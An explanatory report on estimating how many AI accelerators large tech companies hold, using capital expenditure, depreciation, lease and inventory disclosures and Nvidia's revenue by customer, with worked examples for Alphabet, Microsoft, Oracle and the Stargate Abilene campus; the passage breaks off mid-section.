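# Estimating AI Compute Holdings from Capital Expenditure, Depreciation and Lease Disclosures

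## What company accounts record about AI hardware, and who counts as its holder

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. A few large companies own most of the world's accelerators, and they rarely publish how many they have. However, companies listed on a US exchange have to report what they spend on buildings and machines, how quickly they write off the cost and how much rent they have promised to pay. Analysts use these figures to estimate how many chips a company has.

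Investors want the estimate because accelerators are expensive and age quickly, so the size and age of a fleet affect whether the spending will earn a return. Researchers and policymakers want it because a developer's computing capacity limits what models it can train and how many users it can serve. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, writes mainly for researchers, policymakers and the public, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. Under some proposals for overseeing AI, each developer would declare what it ran on its accelerators and how much computation each job took. An overseer would then compare the declared total with what the hardware could have done, so it would need a hardware count from a source other than the developer.

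### One server through the books

Company accounts consist of a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on one day), an income statement (revenue and costs over a period), a cash flow statement (money in and out over the same period) and notes that break the totals down. Suppose a company whose financial year ends on December 31 buys a rack of servers with 72 accelerators for $3.6 million, a made-up price. It spreads the cost of servers evenly over six years, or $50,000 a month for this rack.

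| Date | Event | What enters the accounts | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2026 | Order | No asset and no debt; at most, part of a total for purchase commitments | Notes |
| June 20, 2026 | Delivery | $3.6 million of construction in progress, and the same sum owed to the supplier | Balance sheet, property note |
| August 20, 2026 | Payment | $3.6 million of capital expenditure | Cash flow statement |
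| October 1, 2026 | Entry into service | $3.6 million moves from construction in progress to computer equipment | Property note |
| December 31, 2026 | First year-end | Three months' depreciation, $150,000; book value falls to $3.45 million | Income statement, property note |
| September 30, 2032 | End of useful life | Book value reaches zero; the original $3.6 million stays in the total at cost | Property note |
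| 2034 | Retirement | $3.6 million leaves both the total at cost and the accumulated depreciation | Property note |

Analysts would most like to see hardware orders, but company accounts give the least detail about them. The note on purchase commitments covers all kinds of binding contracts, and companies seldom list chips separately. Oracle had $13.3 billion of firm purchase and similar obligations at May 31, 2026, most of it for data center power. Its capital expenditure in the year ending that day was $55.7 billion. After the year closed, it committed to another $19 billion of cloud infrastructure, which is not included in the $13.3 billion.

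Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent in a period on long-lived assets. The cash flow statement records it when the company pays, which can be months before or after the hardware arrives. Some companies also report their own broader capex figure that includes leased equipment, so two headline figures may not measure the same thing.

Construction in progress covers assets that a company has acquired but not yet put into service, and the company does not depreciate them. At Oracle, it consists mostly of servers, networking equipment and fittings waiting to go into data centers. Oracle's balance rose from $16.5 billion at the end of May 2025 to $40.0 billion a year later, about a third of the cost of all its property and equipment. Treating that total cost as running machines therefore overcounts them, while an estimate based on depreciation alone misses the machines not yet in service.

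Depreciation begins when the machine is ready for use. The yearly charge depends on the machine's useful life, which management estimates. Oracle estimates six years for its servers. A company that chose five would charge $720,000 a year for the rack above instead of $600,000, even though the hardware is the same. The rack may keep working for years after its book value reaches zero. When the company scraps it, the cost and accumulated depreciation fall by the same amount, so the net figure doesn't change and the retirement is very hard to detect from outside.

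Filing adds further delay, since the largest US companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file a quarterly report and 60 days after the year ends to file the annual one. A reader following the rack could therefore learn in early August that equipment had arrived, in early November that the cash had gone out, and by March 1, 2027, a full year after the order, that depreciation had begun. The reports would show only totals that combine the rack with buildings, generators and cable. The chip supplier's accounts record the chips earlier than the buyer's do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia's recording a sale and the chips going live.

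### Leases and separate entities

Many companies rent the building and buy only the machines inside it. Under US accounting rules, the tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet on the day the landlord hands over the asset, recording a right to use the asset and a debt for future rent.

Accountants class a lease as a finance lease if it gives the lessee most of what an owner would have, for example because the term covers most of the asset's life, the payments add up to nearly its full value, or title passes at the end. The lessee treats it much like a purchase with borrowed money, depreciating the asset and recording interest separately. Any other lease is an operating lease, for which the lessee records a level rent expense. The capex line of the cash flow statement excludes payments on both kinds of lease, so a company that leases its servers reports less capex than one that buys the same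 servers.

A signed lease is "not yet commenced" until the lessor hands over the asset. Until then, it is not on the balance sheet and appears only in a note, often in one sentence. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $260 billion of such commitments, nearly all for data centers, compared with $53.3 billion still to pay on leases that had begun.

The landlord is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that exists to own particular assets and borrow against them. When several investors share ownership, people usually call the arrangement a joint venture. If a company controls an SPV under the accounting rules, it consolidates the SPV, meaning it adds the SPV's assets and debts to its own accounts.

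Hyperscalers are the largest data center operators. In the US, they are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity.

### A common unit for unlike chips

A bare count of chips means little when one model does several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, written H100e, after an Nvidia chip that came into wide use in 2023. The conversion uses each chip's rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse kind of calculation precise enough for much AI work:

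H100e = number of chips × (the chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, or 0.66 of an H100, so the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 come to about 920,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 is faster than an H100, at roughly 2.3 H100e per chip. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

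These are theoretical speeds. A chip's actual performance depends on the task, and on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have shown only the 2.6-fold increase.

Companies also describe their fleets in units of electrical power, which can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other building loads, and can be 50% higher.

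### Four ways to hold a chip

"Who holds this compute?" can have four different answers.

Whoever has legal title owns the chip in the ordinary sense and can sell it or pledge it to a lender. The title holder usually records the chip on its balance sheet, but a tenant with a finance lease records equipment that belongs to someone else, and a parent company records what its consolidated SPVs own. Whoever runs the machines and can reassign them or switch them off has operational control. The user is whoever's programs run on them.

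All four are the same for a company that buys servers, puts them in its own building and trains its own models. They differ at the data center site in Abilene, Texas. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program by Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and the AI developer OpenAI to build data centers for OpenAI.

A group of investors financed the buildings. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), a law firm's notice, describes a $3.4 billion joint venture between the developer Crusoe and funds of the asset manager Blue Owl, together with a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase. The deal covered 206 megawatts, all on long lease to a single hyperscale tenant. The notice does not name the tenant, but Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl* cited earlier reports that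 it was Oracle. Crusoe (2025) then announced a second phase, with Primary Digital Infrastructure as an additional sponsor. This brought the venture to $15 billion and the campus to eight buildings, each with room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene campus and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of IT power as of November 1, 2026. The evidence is good for six of the buildings, which account for 764,000 H100e. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors in September that the company had delivered these buildings to the customer, and Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready. For the last two buildings, Epoch AI extrapolated from the pace of construction in satellite images.

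The same campus will therefore appear in several companies' accounts. The joint venture records the buildings and the construction loan. Oracle records the chips, first as construction in progress and later as computer equipment, along with the right to use each building from the day of handover. If the building lease is an operating lease, the landlord also keeps the building on its balance sheet, so adding the two balance sheets together counts it twice. OpenAI would normally record its payments to Oracle as a running cost, with no asset. But a contract for identified machines that only the customer uses and directs can count as a lease, and then the customer also records an asset. Which treatment applies depends on contract terms that outsiders rarely see.

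Oracle has most of the operational control. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, an account of Crusoe by the research firm Sacra, describes the same chain, in which Crusoe leases to Oracle and Oracle rents the compute to OpenAI. OpenAI presumably still decides which jobs run, so control is harder to assign to one company than legal title is.

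These answers can't be assumed to apply to other Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists SoftBank as the expected owner of the hardware in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio, and Oracle as the expected owner elsewhere. The town alone doesn't identify the holder either, because Microsoft has taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site that OpenAI had once planned to use.

Under some contracts, one company can also own chips that another operates. Oracle told investors in 2026 that some large AI customers pay in advance so that it can buy the GPUs, while others buy the GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle. When customers prepay, the chips still appear in Oracle's capex, though the money came from the customers. An estimate based on Oracle's spending would miss the chips that customers supply, even though Oracle runs them.

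It can also be unclear who uses a machine, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models on machines they run themselves. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting treatment, and estimates that this choice changes its figures for the two developers by 10 to 25%. It also notes that a developer may be unable to switch these machines to research, in which case it uses them but does not control them.

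### Who owns most of it

Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It started from chip suppliers' sales and divided the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and company disclosures. An earlier version of the estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%, so a few points of the current figure depend on revisions to the data.

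Google is the largest holder by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs account for nearly 4 million of that (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

Epoch AI tries to record compute as "owned" by the company that controls it, without applying a strict legal or financial test. For example, it will credit Meta with the coming Hyperion data center, although outside investors will own part of it. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which firms have the machines, but the shares may not match any company's balance sheet. The data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

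The figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, the chips added during 2026 would provide more compute than all the chips in that count.

### Counting the same chip twice

Counting chips by owner misses most of the hardware that the best-known AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately. Its median figures for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, particularly where a parent company divides its chips between an AI lab and other business. DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

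Together, the five account for 6.1 million H100e, a little under a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. That fits the argument of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

Adding owners and users together counts many chips twice. The hyperscalers' 71% is about 14.2 million H100e, and adding the developers' 6.1 million gives 20.3 million. That exceeds the world total even without counting the neoclouds, the Chinese companies and every other owner. The two groups overlap because DeepMind's chips are Google's chips, and the compute Anthropic rented in 2025 came mainly from Amazon and Google. Only a small part of the 6.1 million lies outside the hyperscalers' fleets, chiefly SpaceXAI's own machines and what OpenAI rents from CoreWeave.

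Counting Abilene under both Oracle and OpenAI would turn its 1.02 million H100e into 2.04 million. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so a careless tally could count those chips three times.

Using one definition of holding throughout avoids counting the same hardware twice. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company and lists users separately. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture investor, assigns GPUs to an "owner/operator" and does not count them again for tenants. This works as long as the owner and operator are the same company, but they differ when a customer buys GPUs and has Oracle run them.

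An overseer checking declared workloads would care most about the use of chips, but the user's accounts may not include them. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site can perform 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. At full rated speed, that is about 6.4 × 10²⁸ operations a year, the most 8-bit work OpenAI could plausibly declare for the site. But the site's hardware is in Oracle's accounts, in the same line as the servers of Oracle's other customers.

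## From capital expenditure to a number of accelerators

Capital expenditure is the natural starting point for a chip count, because listed companies report it every quarter and discuss it with investors. Turning it into chips takes three more numbers:

accelerators bought = capex × equipment share × AI share ÷ full cost per accelerator

The equipment share is the part of capex spent on servers and networking equipment, as opposed to land, buildings and power supply. The AI share is the part of that equipment spending that goes to AI servers and the networks between them. The full cost per accelerator is what a company pays for a complete AI system, divided by the number of accelerators in it. It must include the ordinary processors, memory, racks and networking because they come out of the same budget, so dividing AI spending by the price of a bare chip would greatly overestimate the number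 of accelerators.

A company with $10 billion of capex, an equipment share of 60%, an AI share of 75% and a full cost of $45,000 per accelerator would have bought 100,000 accelerators. Only the $10 billion would normally appear in its accounts. Executives sometimes give the equipment share on a conference call. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers do not disclose how much of their capex is for AI, so analysts have to assume the rest.

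### How much of the money goes on AI servers

Alphabet gives a fairly clear breakdown of its capex. In October 2026, it told investors that the "vast majority" of the quarter's capex went to technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that spent on servers and networking equipment and the other 35% on data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes these remarks in a quarterly tally of hyperscaler spending.

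Microsoft divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and long-lived assets such as data center sites. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of the September 2025 quarter's capex went to short-lived assets. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put the share at roughly two-thirds. It had reached about 75% by the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

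| Quarter ending | Microsoft's capex | Short-lived share | Implied short-lived spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About 1/2 | $17 billion |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | About 2/3 | $27 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About 3/4 | $34 billion |

Total capex rose 30% in a year, while spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled. Using the 2025 share in late 2026 would have put the latest quarter's spending on short-lived assets at $23 billion, a third too low.

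The AI share is harder to estimate. Microsoft's short-lived assets include ordinary servers, and in 2025 they also included replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that customers increasingly build on both AI and non-AI infrastructure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said on the same call that CPUs matter as much as GPUs for running AI agents. A rack of CPUs dedicated to running agents is arguably AI hardware, even though it contains no accelerators.

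Epoch AI made a rough check that doesn't require splitting the budget. It divided analysts' estimates of Meta's and Microsoft's spending with Nvidia, their main supplier of AI chips, by each company's total capex. The ratio rose quickly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024. If we assume that 60% of capex went to equipment, AI servers accounted for at least half of equipment spending by that year. The true share would be higher, because AI servers also contain parts that Nvidia doesn't sell.

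### What an accelerator costs

Epoch AI puts the usual price of a GB200 rack, one of Nvidia's main products of 2025, at under $50,000 per GPU, including networking. For the neocloud CoreWeave, it assumes $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU. Epoch AI also cites a finding by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis that hyperscalers, the largest buyers, pay 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for the same kinds of servers.

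A rough price per chip is enough to catch a bad figure. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Abilene campus, or $100,000 per chip. The usual price is under $50,000 per chip including networking, which would put the total at about $20 billion.

The chip count is the more believable of the two numbers, since eight buildings with room for 50,000 chips each would also hold 400,000. The $40 billion is more than Oracle's entire capex of about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. It would also have been about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year, while Epoch AI estimates Oracle's share at 7 to 8%. Epoch AI suggests the sum may cover a further expansion of the campus, or equipment other than computers.

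Using the report uncritically would have caused a large error either way. Dividing $40 billion by the usual price gives 800,000 chips, twice the number in the report. Adopting $100,000 as the price of a GB200 would halve the estimate for every other company that buys them.

Google's own chips, TPUs, cost it much less because it doesn't pay Nvidia's market price for them. Epoch AI estimates from disclosures by Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs, so each bare chip cost about $6,000 to $6,500. Epoch AI thinks Google's total TPU-related spending was probably several times higher. If it was three or four times higher, each TPU cost about $18,000 to $26,000, including its server, network and share of the building.

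Newer TPUs may well cost more than that average. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the one gigawatt planned for Anthropic in 2026 would take about 600,000 of them. The price would be $35,000 per chip if the orders covered only that gigawatt, and less if they also covered later deliveries. Anthropic is also an outside customer, so the price it pays is only indirect evidence of what Google pays.

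These differences matter more for compute than for the number of chips. A TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e and a GB200 chip about 2.5. At an assumed full cost of $20,000 per TPUv7, Google would pay about $8,700 per H100e. A company paying $45,000 per GB200 chip would pay $18,000 per H100e, about twice as much. Microsoft reports a smaller advantage for its own Maia 200 accelerator, 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its fleet.

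Prices also change while a company is building. Microsoft said that its $41 billion of capex in the June 2026 quarter included the effect of higher component prices. Memory is a likely cause, since every AI server needs a lot of it. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a $40,000 system and memory prices double, the system costs $48,000 and the same budget buys 17% fewer accelerators. Part of a rise in capex can therefore be inflation, and an estimate that uses last year's price will overstate the number of accelerators bought.

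### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Alphabet spent $51,355 million on property and equipment in the quarter, according to its earnings release, as reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That was more than double the $23,953 million of a year earlier. The table below converts this spending into a number of accelerators in three cases. The capex and the 65% figure come from Alphabet, and the other inputs are assumptions.

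| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | Reported | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Technical infrastructure, share of capex | Assumed ("vast majority") | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Servers and networking, share of technical infrastructure | Reported | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| AI share of servers and networking | Assumed | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Money for AI servers | Calculated | $17.0 billion | $22.5 billion | $28.5 billion |
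| Full cost per accelerator | Assumed | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Accelerators bought | Calculated | 426,000 | 751,000 | 1,427,000 |

The high case is more than three times the low one, although both start from the same capex. The cost per accelerator contributes most to the gap. Varying only that cost in the middle case gives estimates from 563,000 to 1.13 million accelerators. Varying only the AI share gives 601,000 to 901,000, and varying only the technical infrastructure share gives 709,000 to 793,000.

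The average cost per accelerator is so uncertain mainly because Google buys both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs and doesn't publish the mix. The average would be near $20,000 if Google bought mostly TPUs and near $40,000 if it bought mostly Nvidia systems. Knowing the mix would therefore narrow the estimate more than a finer breakdown of capex would.

If every chip were a TPUv7 or from the GB200 generation, the range would be about 1 million to 3.5 million H100e. One quarter's spending would add between 20% and 70% to the roughly 5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Google held at the end of 2025.

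Alphabet's full-year plans offer a partial check. It expects capex of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. The middle case, which assumes $30,000 per accelerator, converts $200 billion of capex into 2.9 million accelerators. In the spring, Epoch AI cited analysts' forecasts of more than 4 million TPUs for the year, of which Anthropic might take about 600,000. That would leave Google at least 3.4 million TPUs, before counting any Nvidia chips. At $20,000 per accelerator, the same capex yields 4.4 million, enough to include some Nvidia chips. An average cost near $20,000 therefore looks more likely than one near $30,000, unless the forecasts were too high or Google sells many more TPUs to outsiders.

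Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so meeting its plan would take another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months. With the middle-case inputs, that would buy 920,000 to 1.07 million more accelerators. Because capex is recorded when the company pays, some of these chips will have arrived earlier, and others will not be running until 2027.

### Why headline figures are hard to compare

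It is tempting to apply Alphabet's inputs to the other hyperscalers, whose spending Fitzgerald tallies side by side.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Expected for 2026, as of January | Expected for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
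| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The total is useful for tracking how fast spending is growing, and it rose 84% from a year earlier. But the companies don't all measure the same thing.

Alphabet reports capex as the cash it paid for property and equipment in the quarter. Microsoft counts assets when it receives them and adds finance leases at their full value when the lease begins. In the June 2026 quarter, Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex but paid only $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Its finance leases came to $5.6 billion, about the size of the gap. Alphabet's cash capex that quarter was $44.9 billion. Alphabet therefore spent 10% more than Microsoft by the headline figures, and 25% more in cash.

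Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion figure for Amazon includes finance leases, but Amazon's $220 billion forecast for the year covers only cash capex. Subtracting the first from the second would therefore give the wrong amount for the rest of the year. Amazon repeated the forecast in October, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

A large minority of Amazon's capex goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's $78.7 billion, or 65%. Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as 73%, which would fit a total of about $70 billion, perhaps one without the finance leases. Estimating from Amazon's total instead of AWS's spending would inflate the chip count by about half. Even the AWS figure covers buildings and ordinary servers as well as Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium chips.

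Oracle leases its data centers and buys the machines inside them. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex was for equipment, and that land, buildings and power came through leases. Its capex therefore buys more chips per dollar than that of a company that builds its own data centers.

With Alphabet's middle-case shares, about $33 billion of Oracle's $55.7 billion of capex in the year to May 2026 would be equipment. If "vast majority" means 90%, Oracle's equipment spending was about $50 billion, and the estimate based on Alphabet's shares is about a third too low. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment for 2025, raising its estimate of Oracle's share of Nvidia's data center revenue to 7 to 8%, from the roughly 6% implied by Oracle's capex relative to Meta's and Microsoft's.

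### Microsoft's reduced forecast as a test

In October, Microsoft lowered its expected capex for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to about $170 billion. It had spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood told analysts that the shortfall reflected delays in capacity Microsoft had expected from third parties (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

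The formula makes the missing $5 billion look like a loss of chips. With a short-lived share of 75%, an assumed AI share of 75% and an assumed price of $45,000 per GPU, it would show Microsoft ending the year with 62,500 fewer accelerators than planned.

However, Hood's explanation makes that number doubtful. Third-party capacity means data centers or computing that other companies provide to Microsoft. If Microsoft takes a building on a finance lease, it records the full value of the lease as capex on the day of handover. In the June quarter, its finance leases were mainly for large data center sites. A late building would therefore lower the forecast even if Microsoft bought the same number of GPUs, although some of them might be unusable until the building was ready.

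The split of Microsoft's spending fits this account. Between the June and September quarters, its spending on long-lived assets fell from about $14 billion to $11 billion, while its spending on short-lived assets rose by nearly $7 billion. These figures are rough because Microsoft rounds the share of spending it reports for each category.

But some third parties supply GPUs along with the building. According to a CNBC report cited by EconoTimes, Microsoft asked the neocloud IREN to upgrade the networking in capacity IREN was preparing, which delayed the start of service for some of that capacity to January or February. IREN confirmed a delay caused partly by a customer's design change, but did not name the customer. If the whole $5 billion was for GPU systems at $45,000 per chip, about 110,000 GPUs were late. Microsoft would still expect them a few months later, and IREN or another supplier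 would own them.

The same cut could therefore mean no change in chip deliveries or a delay to more than 100,000 chips. The formula gives 62,500 chips because it applies Microsoft's average spending split to a change that may have come entirely from buildings or entirely from GPU systems. The formula is safer to use on a company's total spending than on a revision to a forecast.

The method's estimate of Microsoft's total agrees well with one based on power capacity. The June quarter's $41 billion of capital expenditure, with a short-lived share of two-thirds and the same assumptions about AI share and cost, gives about 456,000 accelerators. Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt of capacity that quarter. Epoch AI estimates that each GPU in a GB200 or GB300 rack needs 2,080 to 2,258 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so a gigawatt would support 443,000 to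 481,000 GPUs.

The method is too rough to expect such a close match. Some of that gigawatt will power ordinary servers, and some may go to cooling or to rented capacity whose chips belong to someone else. Microsoft may also have bought the machines in earlier quarters. Still, the two calculations share almost no inputs, so a badly wrong price or AI share would probably have made their results differ more.

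### Chips that do not pass through capex

Google now sells complete TPU systems to other companies as well as using them itself. Until it delivers a system, it records the hardware as inventory (goods held for sale). Money spent on inventory reduces operating cash flow and never appears in capex.

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase in its earnings release, as Rijo points out, but it told investors on its earnings call that it had built up inventory to support TPU sales. If the $10.9 billion increase were all finished TPU systems at $20,000 per chip, it would represent about 540,000 chips, more than the low-case estimate for all the chips Alphabet bought through capex in the third quarter. The real number is presumably smaller, because the inventory may include loose components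 and Alphabet also sells phones and other devices.

An estimate of the fleet Google will keep should leave these chips out, because they will soon belong to customers, but an estimate of all the accelerators in Google's possession on a given day should include them. Counting every TPU that Broadcom ships as part of Google's fleet would overstate it, because the total includes systems that Google has sold and those Anthropic buys directly. If Google decided to keep some of the systems it built for sale, their cost could move from inventory to equipment without any new capex.

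Capex also excludes rented hardware. Microsoft uses GPU capacity from several neoclouds, and Hood mentioned on the July call that operating lease payments were rising. The formula assigns none of those machines to Microsoft, which is correct only if the count is by owner.

Capex also excludes chips that a company has ordered but not paid for. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, though these also cover electricity and video rights.

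### Epoch AI's direct model for Meta and Microsoft

Epoch AI has sketched such a calculation for Meta and Microsoft, whose capex is the easiest to interpret because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. The model estimates each company's Nvidia purchases directly from its total capex. For 2025, the estimates put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue and Microsoft at about 18%.

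Nvidia's data center revenue that year was roughly $200 billion, going by Epoch AI's remark that $10 billion would be about 5% of it. The model therefore implies that Meta spent about $22 billion with Nvidia, or 31% of its $72 billion of capex, and that Microsoft spent about $36 billion, or 33% of its roughly $110 billion. For comparison, the middle case for Alphabet puts 44% of capex into AI servers, but that figure is for a later year and includes server parts that Nvidia would not supply.

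Epoch AI's main estimates, which start from analysts' figures for Nvidia's customers, are about 13% for Meta and 21% for Microsoft. The capex model's estimates are about 15% lower for both companies. Epoch AI considers the two methods consistent and leaves a full capex model for future work. The 15% gap is small compared with the threefold range for Alphabet, though Meta and Microsoft are easier to estimate because they buy most of their accelerators from one supplier.

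The estimates for Meta are not fully independent, because both use its capex. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that a smaller fraction of Meta's capex went to Nvidia, even though AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's spending, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13%. But Epoch AI's direct model gave 11%. The two-point difference is worth about $4 billion, or nearly 90,000 GPUs at $45,000 each.

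Epoch AI did not extend the direct model to Google or Amazon. Google's capex in 2025 was about $90 billion, $18 billion more than Meta's, and Epoch AI thinks Google spent significantly more than that difference on TPUs and their data centers. This fits analysts' view that Google buys less from Nvidia than Meta does, but it only loosely limits how much less.

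## Checking the count against chip suppliers' revenue

Analysts can also estimate how many accelerators a supplier sold in total and divide them among its customers. Nearly all of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from AI hardware, whereas a buyer's capex also covers land and buildings. Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in the year ending January 25, 2026, according to *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report. Computing products accounted for $162.4 billion and networking for the rest. Dividing the total among customers is hard because Nvidia doesn't publish sales by named customer.

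The calculation for one buyer is:

accelerators bought = supplier's total chips sold × buyer's share of supplier's revenue × discount correction

Epoch AI estimates the total by combining suppliers' revenue with analysts' estimates of chip prices and any sales volumes that companies disclose. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported on the resulting database when it launched in January. By then, the B300 chip brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, so pricing every sale as an H100 would have made the estimate badly wrong.

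Before dividing up the chips, Epoch AI removes the weaker models that Nvidia designed for China, since US hyperscalers have no reason to buy them. It assumes that the hyperscalers buy the remaining models in the same mix as other customers.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Nvidia has often told investors what share of data center revenue comes from its largest customers, without giving a figure for each.

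| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term for the customers | Share of data center revenue | Companies it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
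| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four plus Meta |

The company lists are Epoch AI's interpretation. Meta has no cloud business, so Epoch AI counts it as a hyperscaler but not a cloud provider. If the four cloud companies made up 50% of revenue in mid-2025, all five hyperscalers made up about 60%. The hyperscalers' share of "slightly over 50%" in January 2026 was therefore a drop from about 60%, and Nvidia said at the time that other customers had led its growth.

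Epoch AI splits the total by company using two sets of outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Alphabet at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI uses only the proportions between Omdia's numbers, scaling them so that the five companies make up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. This gives Microsoft 18% and Meta 8.4%, close to Bloomberg's figures.

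Omdia's counts may be too low. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 generation) that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure for Meta. Meta never confirmed whether it bought that many. The planned purchase would have been 12.5% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates were sold in 2024.

Epoch AI averages the two sets and divides by 0.88, because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. It then adjusts the shares for 2025 until they fit both Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capex:

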